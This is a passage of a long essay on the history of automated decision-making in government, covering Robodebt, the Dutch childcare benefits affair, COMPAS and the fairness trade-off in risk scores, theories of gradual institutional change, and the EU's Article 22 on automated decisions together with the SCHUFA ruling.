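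The bill became law without either amendment. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee issued *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. They changed the rules on matters such as sentencing hearings and support for witnesses but left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. The presumption that put the burden on the subpostmasters was still in place more than six years after Fraser's judgment.

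### How Australia averaged people's incomes

Horizon sometimes got its sums wrong. The Australian scheme known as Robodebt did its sums correctly, but they could not establish what people owed.

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only an annual total from each employer. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the tax office's records with its own. If a person did not supply more detail, the department divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period of work and recalculated the benefit using this average.

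A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for the first half of the year and correctly receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year without saying when she started.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
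| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Total due for 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She followed every rule and now faces a demand for $5,850. A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, but hid it while claiming for 13 of those fortnights, would really owe that amount. Both have the same annual income, so nobody can distinguish the two cases by a calculation based on that figure.

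### Who had to find the payslips

Centrelink, the department's benefits service, had matched tax records against benefit claims for years. Staff examined the most suspicious cases and could ask employers for missing payslips. They sometimes used averaging, but mainly as a last resort. Under the new scheme, the department largely stopped asking employers and told benefit recipients to explain the difference online. Many had to look for payslips that were five or more years old, although Centrelink had previously advised people to keep them for only six months.

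The department had checked about 20,000 cases a year manually. When it automated the process in late 2016, it was starting about 20,000 a week, according to a Senate committee that examined the scheme in 2017. Some letters went to old addresses, and if nobody answered, the department could raise a debt from the average. The early letters also left out the phone number of the team handling the cases, much as the Dutch traffic agency had left its number off penalty notices.

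People could still appeal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at his level, and the department did not appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public. The department could therefore cancel one person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income.

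The courts first ruled on the method in November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*. Deanna Amato had lost part of a tax refund to a debt based on averaging. After she sued, the department recalculated the debt from her actual pay and found she owed almost nothing. The government then conceded, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the department's information could not show that she owed the money. Days before the ruling, the department had announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

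When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. The government had agreed to repay or cancel the debts, and the settlement added $112 million in compensation. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration".

### Legal advice that nobody acted on

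The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands.

In late 2014, before the launch, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet neither mentioned averaging nor said that the law needed to change. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. She also found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman when he investigated the scheme in 2017.

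The error itself came mainly from the officials' instruction, which the software carried out exactly as they intended. The instruction was simple, and anyone with a calculator could have found the flaw. Automation mattered because it made the error easy to repeat. If officers had still had to examine each case, the department could have made the same mistake only about 20,000 times a year, and some officers would probably have telephoned an employer.

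Holding individuals to account has taken longer. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. That September the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to court approval, after lawyers for the victims argued that the Royal Commission's evidence revealed more serious wrongdoing than they had known about in 2021.

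### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they had been entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years officials took an all-or-nothing approach, under which a parent who could not prove she had paid her whole share might have to return the entire year's benefit.

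Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers 90 per cent of it, and the parent must pay €1,200. She can show receipts for only €1,000 of her share. If the benefit were recalculated as 90 per cent of the €11,800 she can account for, she would return €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she had to return the full €10,800.

That demand came from officials' interpretation of the benefits law, not from an algorithm. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that interpretation until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans.

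From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model that learned from past cases to give each application a risk score, and staff manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The score could therefore expose a parent to an investigation because she was a foreign national, and the harsh rule then turned any missing receipt into a large debt. Officials would still have ruined some families without the model. In one of the best-known groups of cases, families in Eindhoven lost their benefits because an anti-fraud team suspected their childminding agency. Investigators decided to stop payments to whole groups of parents before establishing that any of them had done something wrong.

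Like the subpostmasters, these parents struggled to learn what they had to disprove. Officials often did not tell them which document was missing, and the files some parents finally received in 2019 had many pages blacked out. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to the harm. The government had already promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim when it resigned the following month.

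## Why no single date stands out

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, and the crashes, trials and inquiries in the other cases can also be dated. The earlier transfer of control to the systems is much harder to date. There are several theories about why, and each fits some cases better than others.

### Four ways for rules to change

The British House of Lords has changed enormously without being replaced. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, recall that the early Labour Party wanted to eliminate the chamber but never did. Instead, governments of different parties cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and later removed most of the hereditary ones. No single reform made the chamber the significant defender of civil liberties it is now.

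Political scientists long found such changes hard to explain because many saw institutions as stable until an outside shock broke them up. In their introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen complained that researchers tended to understate change or treat it as minor adjustments that kept the existing system going. An official approving a new letter template probably also sees it as a minor adjustment.

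Mahoney and Thelen use four types of gradual change that Streeck and Thelen had proposed. Each has a fairly close match among the cases.

| Type | What happens to the rules | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Dutch traffic fines, which moved from criminal to administrative law |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones and change how they work | Mortgages, where Freddie Mac added a credit score to the usual review of a borrower's history |
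| Drift | The rules stay the same, but new circumstances change their effect | Dutch student grants, where officers still had to assess each application after a computer had taken over most of the work |
| Conversion | The rules stay the same, but people apply them in a new way | Federal parole, where the board used its existing power over individual releases to set customary terms for everyone |

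*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives simpler examples of both. The US minimum wage drifts because rising prices reduce its value unless Congress raises it. Companies converted the Sherman Act of 1890, which Congress had meant to break up business trusts, by persuading federal courts to use it against labour unions.

Displacement and layering change the written rules, so the change has a date. With layering, that date can mislead, because the first addition looks minor and may become important only later. Drift and conversion can happen without leaving a date. Mahoney and Thelen explain that rules depend on unstated assumptions, which can change while the text stays the same. For example, a rule that an officer must assess every application assumes that the officer reads each one.

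The student grants office fits its type, drift, least well. Drift is supposed to come from outside the institution. The growth in applicants did, but the ministry chose to install the computers.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that the type of change a case undergoes depends on whether defenders of the old arrangement can block change and how much freedom people have in applying the rules. They expect conversion where defenders are weak and the rules leave a lot of freedom. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) expects it where opponents of reform can block new legislation, so reformers have to work within the old law.

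The parole case fits Mahoney and Thelen's theory better than Hacker's. Congress wrote the guidelines into statute in 1976, so the impossibility of legislation probably does not explain why the board had acted alone. But one case is weak evidence for a theory, and Hacker developed his to explain American welfare policy.

Hacker's main contribution is to show that formal rules can stay the same because someone has worked to prevent change. A little-noticed clause in a 1974 pensions law exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and afterwards they only had to stop Congress from changing the clause. The long delay in replacing the old FICO score for mortgages is somewhat similar, since the regulator postponed the change after the industry complained. No comparable effort to prevent change has come to light in the Dutch grants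 office.

Gradual change may be hard to find. In *Reassessing Policy Drift*, Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) point out that Hacker's concept of policy drift sets a high bar for evidence because inaction is difficult to see. Gradual change can also meet resistance. The political scientist Capoccia argues that existing institutions may let the people in charge channel, delay or prevent it, especially if those people control the timing of reform. The New York Stock Exchange kept its trading floor at the centre of its business for about twenty years after London's emptied, partly because a rule protected the floor's prices.

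### Small steps that are hard to undo

Suppose an office has 100 officers, each of whom can train one newcomer a year. Every year a computer takes over another tenth of the original caseload, ten officers leave, and the office hires nobody. After the first year, the office could easily reverse the change, because 90 officers can train ten new ones within a year.

After nine years the office has ten officers left. They could train ten more in the first year, those twenty could train another twenty in the second, and the office would be back to full strength in the fourth. After ten years nobody is left to do the training. The tenth year's loss is no larger than the first year's, but it ends the office's ability to rebuild from its own staff.

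Each manager in this example made a reasonable choice, since the officers who left no longer had any cases. Each also compared the next step only with the office as it was that year. Someone deciding in 1986 whether the Dutch grants office still needed its officers would have seen people who mostly approved what the computer proposed. Removing them seemed to make little difference because earlier steps had already taken away most of their work.

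The real cases broadly fit this pattern. The Dutch minister could stop INSPECT, the food inspectors' system, when most of the inspectors surveyed were still working without it. Colorado faced a long and costly rebuild after relying on its benefits software for two decades. The two systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

Going back is hard but still possible. Mahoney and Thelen note that important strands of research regard complete lock-in as rare, and Colorado decided to rebuild. An office with good written records could use them to train new officers after the last experienced one had left. But the Swedish agencies, for example, lacked clear records of what their software did.

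The Dutch traffic reform is an exception to this pattern. It was one large step, and the legislature took it knowing it would remove individual assessment from most cases.

### Systems that people stop noticing

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argued that whether a technical system becomes infrastructure depends on how people relate to it as well as on what it is made of. *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016) summarises the properties of infrastructure. Members of the organisation take it for granted, it is built into other arrangements, and it grows on top of older systems. It also changes piece by piece, with nobody really in charge of the whole, and becomes visible when it breaks down.

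A launch date can be hard to find partly because systems grow piecemeal. Each program and database in the Dutch income tax system had a beginning, but agencies linked them one by one into the chain that now helps determine what a family receives.

People tend to notice technical systems when they break down, so the dates they remember are usually those of failures rather than of when institutions gave the systems authority. The crash of 6 May 2010 drew attention to automated trading more than three years after the New York exchange had fully opened its quotes to its matching engine.

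The Horizon case shows one problem with the claim that infrastructure becomes visible only when it breaks. Subpostmasters noticed the software whenever it showed a shortfall they could not explain. Post Office managers could take the same software for granted, because a false shortfall looked like theft. Breakdowns therefore drew the attention of the subpostmasters they harmed long before anyone with the power to change the system took notice.

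The parole score does not fit this explanation, because the board published it. People could see the score and still disagree about whether it was an aid or a rule.

### Change that nobody intended

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a broader account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He wrote about "technological drift", which he associated with uncertainty and a lack of intention. In his account, people adopt technologies for limited purposes, and the technologies combine to produce a result that no one chose. Hacker uses "drift" differently, for a rule that stays the same while its surroundings change, and he thinks people often keep the rule unchanged on purpose.

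A researcher could tell the two kinds of drift apart by looking for someone who wanted the outcome and acted to bring it about. Bovens and Zouridis describe no such person in the grants office. Managers wanted to process more applications, and each new program helped. London's share market, which many engineers automated piece by piece, is similar.

The American cases were much more deliberate. The federal parole board wanted to make its examiners' decisions more consistent, and Freddie Mac wanted credit data that brokers could not alter. Neither had to intend everything that followed, such as the use of parts of the parole score in sentencing. Winner's idea is hard to refute because almost any long history includes consequences that nobody planned.

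Winner's narrower idea of "reverse adaptation" is more useful here. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, explains that he used the term for the process in which people adjust their aims to suit the technical means they have. The new Dutch traffic law, for example, left no room for circumstances such as a missing road sign. Once the aim is to impose a fixed penalty for a measured speed, a camera looks like an improvement on a police officer, and losing the officer's discretion no longer counts as a drawback.

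If aims change along with the tools, people lose the standard by which they might have noticed a transfer of authority. An agency that measures itself by speed and consistency will record automation as years of steady progress. Courts can sometimes apply the older standard. Bovens and Zouridis mention that an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules that designers had coded into the student grants software. The judges could do this because they compared the program's result with the statute, regardless of the designers' aims.

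### Five candidates for a turning point

A sceptic might say that this theory is unnecessary, because every system had a first day of use and most had a dated regulation or letter. On this view, the turning points existed, but outsiders did not pay attention to them because they were technical.

The table lists five public dates to test this. It shows when effective control moved relative to each date and whether the rules named a different decision-maker.

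| Candidate | When control moved | Main evidence | New decision-maker named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Student Finance Act, 1986 | Before | By the early 1980s officers did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals | Yes, an independent agency replaced a directorate of the ministry |
| Dutch traffic fines system, 1990 | At | Computers began issuing fines without human intervention | Yes, a central agency took over from police, prosecutors and judges |
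| Federal parole guidelines, 1973 | Probably at | Examiners now needed written reasons and a colleague's approval to leave the range | No |
| Freddie Mac's mortgage letter, 1995 | Mostly after | Lenders first added the score to their usual review, and 660 later became a boundary | No |
| Regulation NMS, 2005 | After, for shares listed in New York | The exchange fully opened its quotes to its matching engine in October 2006 | No |

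Only the traffic fines system had a full, visible turning point, when the decision-maker and the practice changed on the same public date. Even there, individual assessment had already weakened slightly.

In the student grants case, the law ratified a shift that had already happened, and the 1976 parole statute did the same for the board's guidelines. The parole entry in the table is less certain than it looks, because examiners might have chosen similar terms without the grid.

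The parole guidelines, the mortgage letter and Regulation NMS can all be dated, but few outsiders probably saw them as transfers of authority, though this is partly a guess. On paper they were a grid of customary terms, an extra item in a loan file and a rule about share prices. Prisoners, mortgage brokers and traders on the New York floor had good reason to notice the change, and the specialists certainly understood that the exchange's new engine threatened their jobs.

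The sceptic is therefore right about much of the evidence. If a turning point only requires practice to change around a public date, the traffic fines and the parole guidelines both qualify. If the change can come a year or two later, Regulation NMS also qualifies. The table cannot show how common any of these patterns is, because its five dates are among the best documented and are not a representative sample.

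The objection is hard to apply to the grants office because too many dates could count as the first day, from the arrival of the first computers in the mid-1960s to the reorganisation around 1996. A historian could defend several of these as the turning point, but would have to explain why the others were not.

### No turning point, or none noticed

The sceptic's argument depends on the difference between there being no turning point and nobody noticing one. Control could have moved in a single afternoon without anyone noticing.

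Suppose officials in a benefits office rejected 30 per cent of a computer's proposals in 1975 and 2 per cent in 1982. If the rate fell by four percentage points every year, there was no turning point. But if it stayed at 30 per cent until a new form arrived in 1979, then fell to 2 per cent within a month, the turning point was that month. The law, the job titles and the letters to applicants could be identical in both cases.

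A researcher needs the override rate for each year to tell them apart. Finding out whether anyone noticed requires other sources, such as newspapers, parliamentary debates and staff complaints from the time.

Bovens and Zouridis describe a gradual reduction in officers' discretion over Dutch student grants, but they do not give yearly figures. There was most likely no turning point, though old rejection slips could still show that there was one.

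The two situations also call for different precautions. If control moves suddenly and unnoticed, requiring institutions to announce each new form or program in advance might be enough to start a debate. Announcements would not be enough if control moves by four points a year, because each change would be too small to argue about. Someone would have to measure the total change at regular intervals.

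## How each shift came to public notice

None of the institutions in these cases appears to have measured how much control it was handing over. The public usually learned about these shifts years later, from critics, reporters, court cases and market crashes, although the earliest warnings came before the systems existed.

### Machines for governing

On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper Le Monde published a review of *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener about control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer was Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with an interest in logic. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) points out that hardly any computers existed then, and certainly none in France. Dubarle nevertheless thought a machine could run a postal cheque centre and deal with every situation that arose there. He also thought a machine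 for managing a bank was possible.

Dubarle gave much more space to a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which would collect information about markets and opinion, predict what people would do and work out the state's best move. The state could then offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation. He doubted that this would happen soon, because people react to events in ways that upset predictions.

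The postal cheques were the better forecast, because computers took over the routine work of one office at a time, with no central machine directing them. Triclot adds that Dubarle missed the idea of a universal machine, which can take on a new task when given a new program. That flexibility mattered because an office that bought a computer to store records could later use the same machine to decide cases.

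Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he published in 1950 and later revised. He thought such machines were far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves, but he worried that some people would use them to control others. He also warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn applies its rules literally, so nobody should rely on one without first examining those rules. Colorado's benefits software, which denied Medicaid to cancer patients under rules that were not in any law, closely fits this warning. Wiener was thinking mostly of people who choose to hand a decision to a machine, but nobody in the Dutch student grants office ever clearly faced that choice.

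*Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints Dubarle's article and one that Le Monde published in 1980. In the 1980 article, Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's elite school for civil servants, wrote that the average French person already appeared in 200 files. He worried that computers could deduce things that people had never disclosed. He also wrote that slow paperwork had often let people escape the rules, and that computers were making this harder.

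### Records and computers in 1973

*Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, an American government report published in July 1973, dealt more directly with everyday administration. The Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems wrote it for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Most of the committee's members had probably felt no urgency when they began, but after hearing more than 100 witnesses, they concluded that records systems could affect people far more easily than people could affect the systems.

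The report's second chapter, *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, describes a problem of proof that recurred in later disputes. The National Driver Register helped states identify licence applicants who had lost a licence elsewhere. Its computer produced up to 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff reduced to about 500 probable ones. About a quarter of those were wrong, so some 125 people a day might have to prove that they had never lost a licence. States were only supposed to treat a match as a reason to look further, but at least one put the whole burden of proof on the applicant.

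The chapter also warned that data-processing specialists sometimes treated social policy questions as matters of efficient technique. It described a computer in Paris that paid allowances to 700,000 families and broke down when the rates changed. The office had to go back to manual work to clear the backlog.

The committee proposed five principles. There should be no secret records systems, and people should be able to see their records, correct them and stop their use for other purposes. Organisations should make sure that data were reliable for their intended use. That last principle might have stopped Robodebt's income averaging. But none of the five let a person challenge the rule applied to her record, so a cancer patient in Colorado could have had an accurate record and still lost her Medicaid.

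The chapter dismissed the idea that computers could take over anything without being programmed to. This was reasonable in 1973, but most of the later trouble came from systems that worked as programmed.

One committee member, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, went further in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He argued that computers should not make decisions that call for human wisdom, even if they became able to. He also described large programs that many people had patched over the years until nobody understood them, although organisations still depended on them. The old Dutch tax and benefit programs later fitted this description well. It applies less well to the federal parole score or to Robodebt, whose arithmetic anyone could follow.

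### Naming the shift in criminal justice

Scholars described the general move towards risk scoring long before it became a public dispute. In their 1992 article "The New Penology", Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon argued that criminal justice was turning away from diagnosing individuals and judging what they deserved, and towards sorting offenders into risk groups and trying to manage those groups efficiently. A parolee's return to prison, once seen as a sign that rehabilitation had failed, became an expected event that the system could plan for.

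*Reflexiones sobre los orígenes de la justicia actuarial* traces Feeley's interest in actuarial justice to bail reform in the 1960s. In New York, volunteers from what became the Vera Institute interviewed people soon after arrest and recommended release without bail for those with strong local ties, such as a steady job or a telephone account. The reformers wanted to free poor defendants, and dozens of cities copied them. The law professor Caleb Foote wanted courts to enforce a constitutional right to bail instead, but attracted much less support. Feeley came to see the reform as part of a shift that weakened the right to bail and established preventive detention. The people responsible were his friends and heroes, which may help to explain why so few of them saw it as a threat.

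Critics objected that the new penology was old practice in new language, that officials still used their own judgment, and that a politics of revenge had overtaken risk management. Feeley accepts that old practices survived but thinks a new way of framing problems matters even if officials apply it incompletely. *Waste Managers*, a study of parole agents, calls Feeley and Simon's evidence about institutions compelling. Virginia's judges ignored many of the recommendations they received, which suggests that the criticism about officials using their own judgment also has some force.

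In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that prediction could defeat its own purpose. *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross 2008) reviews his case, part of which concerns what he called a ratchet effect. Suppose 100 people carry drugs in one neighbourhood and 50 in another. If police catch a tenth of them in each, they make ten arrests in the first and five in the second. If they respond by searching the first neighbourhood twice as hard, they make 20 arrests there and still make five in the second. The first neighbourhood's share of arrests rises from two-thirds to four-fifths, although the number of people carrying drugs in each has not changed. A score based on arrest records would then overstate the difference in drug carrying between the two.

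Harcourt also argued that technical progress in prediction had distorted ideas of just punishment. Gross was less willing to blame the technology. She pointed out that most early parole models included race as a factor, and doubted that anyone could separate the history of prediction from the history of racial thinking. According to her review, the US federal government and 27 states, including California, had adopted parole prediction instruments by 2004.

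### The COMPAS dispute

In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned that using risk scores in sentencing could worsen racial disparities. The subject reached a much wider public in May 2016, when the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, the commercial risk score later at issue in *State v. Loomis*.

ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. Among those who were not charged, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high rating, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with similar scores reoffended at similar rates.

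Both claims can be true. In the example below, half of group A reoffends but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 60 | 24 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high risk and do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |

The score is fair by Northpointe's kind of measure, because two-thirds of the people rated high risk in each group reoffend (40 of 60 in group A and 16 of 24 in group B). ProPublica's kind of measure is the share of people who do not reoffend but are wrongly rated high risk, which is 40 per cent in group A (20 of 50) but only 10 per cent in group B (8 of 80).

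Better programming cannot remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its high-risk ratings that prove correct, and *c* the share of its reoffenders whom the score catches. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

In the example, *v* is two-thirds and *c* is 0.8 for both groups. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so A's rate of false alarms must be four times B's. If a score's ratings are equally reliable in two groups with different reoffending rates, its rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders cannot both be the same in the two groups. The only exceptions are a score that never gives a wrong high-risk rating and one that flags no reoffenders. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova,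 circulated proofs of closely related results within months of the investigation.

Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and that choice is political even if a company makes it while designing a product. The figures for *p* are also open to doubt because they count new charges, so a group's recorded reoffending rate rises if police watch it more closely, as Harcourt's argument predicts.

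Scholars had discussed the subject for 24 years, mostly in general terms, when ProPublica published the stories and photographs of individual people along with a measure of racial harm. The dispute that followed was largely about whether the risk score was fair, and much less about how heavily judges relied on it.

### How long recognition took

Other systems came to notice in different ways. The table below gives the years between each system's first use and the first public finding or law that acknowledged its role or its faults. The warnings are early and well documented, though older complaints may survive in case files or local newspapers. In one of these warnings, the legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that bond ratings were valuable largely because regulations rewarded investors for using them.

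| System | First use | Early public warning | First official finding or law | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grants | Mid-1960s; in control by the early 1980s | None known before the law | 1986, Student Finance Act | About 20 years, or 5 from control |
| Federal parole score | 1972 | 1975, court challenge | 1976, statute | 4 years |
| Bond ratings in brokers' capital rules | 1975 | 1999, Partnoy | 2010, Dodd-Frank Act | 35 years |
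| Dutch traffic fines | 1990 | None known before the law | 1990, traffic law | None |
| Credit scores in mortgage buying | 1995 | No clear first warning | 2007, Federal Reserve report | 12 years |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2009, Computer Weekly | 2019, High Court | 20 years |
| Colorado benefits software | 2004 | 2005, newspapers | 2005, Deloitte review | About 1 year |
| New York exchange's fully opened matching engine | 2006 | By January 2010, SEC | September 2010, CFTC and SEC | 4 years |
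| COMPAS in Wisconsin | 2012 | 2014, Holder | 2016, *State v. Loomis* | 4 years |
| Dutch childcare risk model | 2013 | 2017, ombudsman, on the treatment of families | 2020, data protection authority | 7 years |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2016, benefit recipients | 2019, Federal Court | 4 years |
| Tennessee Medicaid system | 2019 | 2020, lawsuit | 2024, federal court | 5 years |

These lags measure slightly different things. The student grants and parole statutes approved what officials were already doing, while the Dodd-Frank Act required agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Most of the courts found fault, but Wisconsin's let judges keep using COMPAS with a written warning. Robodebt's lag would be about two years if it ended with the March 2017 tribunal ruling, but the public could not read that ruling.

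Problems came to public notice quickly when they harmed many people at once. Colorado's software failed across the state within months, and traders across the country saw the 2010 crash as it happened. Horizon's faults took longer to emerge because its victims worked in separate branches, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having problems. Computer Weekly published several of their stories together in 2009, which made it harder to believe that each had lost or stolen money. A court did not find the software at fault until 2019.

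Lawsuits helped because courts can order an organisation to hand over documents and make officials answer questions under oath. But a lawsuit needs someone who can pay for it or find a lawyer to take it, and a settlement can end the case before a judge comments on the system. Public inquiries have similar powers and can look beyond a single claim. But in Britain and Australia they began after the scandals had become public, so they mostly explained failures that other people had found.

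### Systems nobody hears about

Most of these systems are well known because something went wrong. Suppose that of 100 automated systems, 90 worked well and ten harmed people. If five of the harmful ones became scandals, a historian who relied on newspapers and court records would find only those five, and would miss the other five harmful systems as well as the 90 that worked.

Selection also distorts the lags. A system whose faults nobody has officially recognised has no finding to put in the table, so the longest lags are missing. Some of the shortest are probably missing too, because the table would likely omit an agency that found and fixed an error in its first month. The typical lag could therefore be longer or shorter than the table suggests.

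Niu's study of Chinese emperors and their eunuchs also includes a statistical test of whether failures are harder to see in some countries than in others. The test uses 80 country-years from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. For each country-year, Niu recorded whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported failures, listed any incident. He compared this with the country's score the year before on the UN's Online Service Index, which rates how far governments have moved their services online.

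When a country's score rose by 0.1 on this 0-to-1 scale, the estimated chance of any recorded incident fell by about ten percentage points. The estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. A second model reached the 5 per cent level, but it excluded countries that had recorded incidents every year or never, which left only six countries and 48 country-years. The index did not predict how many incidents a country had relative to its population.

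Niu concludes that states with higher capacity have fewer publicly visible AI failures. The evidence is narrow because Niu tested only one aspect of capacity, online services, against visibility. Niu also acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish a government that prevents failures from one that hides them.

He nevertheless takes the possibility of hidden failures seriously and cites Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair, which both went on for years in highly digitised countries. These examples show that failures can stay hidden, but they come from the same biased selection. There is no comparable list of digitised agencies that found their errors early and corrected them.

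An agency may receive few complaints because it makes few errors or because people don't complain about the errors it makes. Auditors could tell which by rechecking a random sample of its decisions, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

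## Laws that promise a human decision

In March 1974 Le Monde revealed a French government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. The protests that followed led to a data protection law in January 1978. Much of the law, like the principles the American committee had proposed in 1973, dealt with record-keeping, but two articles dealt with decisions.

Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that profiled them. Public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for their decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results an institution used against them. The American principles had no equivalent.

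On a plain reading of the law, a French court in 1978 could not have based a sentence on a risk score such as COMPAS. A bank could have used a score to refuse a loan if it also had some other reason. European law later adopted only the second, weaker rule.

### What "solely" leaves out

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive, reproduced by Better Regulation, took up the idea. It gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing of data" meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, replaced it. *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, as the new article is titled, covers any decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that has legal or similarly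 significant effects on someone.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the result.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a nominal human review can leave people with less protection than no review at all. Suppose the parking clerk's town is in the EU. If signing a letter she has not checked counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply, and a refused applicant has no right under it to a proper review. He would gain that right if the town dismissed her and let the program send the letters. The barristers' chambers Cloisters, in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, call the "solely"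 qualification a long-standing concern.

European data protection regulators issued guidance in 2018 stating that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The Spanish authority's test for meaningful oversight takes the same approach. But an applicant who receives a signed letter cannot tell how long the clerk spent on his file.

The exception for decisions authorised by law matters even more in public administration, where software took over decisions earliest, and it makes the European right weakest there. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act expressly allows agencies to make decisions automatically, which helps explain how software could settle most of the decisions that the Swedish auditors counted in 2019, when the GDPR was already in force. Dutch law also exempts many public decisions that do not involve profiling.

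### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

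The data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

The Court identified three conditions in Article 22. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

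The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, partly because under the preamble a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that it could cover calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA had produced the score by automated profiling. The score's effect depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that a score with this much influence affects a person significantly, so producing it is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

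The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made the decision. The bank would be unable to explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ would therefore get no explanation, despite having rights against both.

The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Scoring of this kind is illegal unless one of the three exceptions covers it. A national law can authorise it only with safeguards that include at least human intervention and a chance to contest the result. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law met these conditions, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

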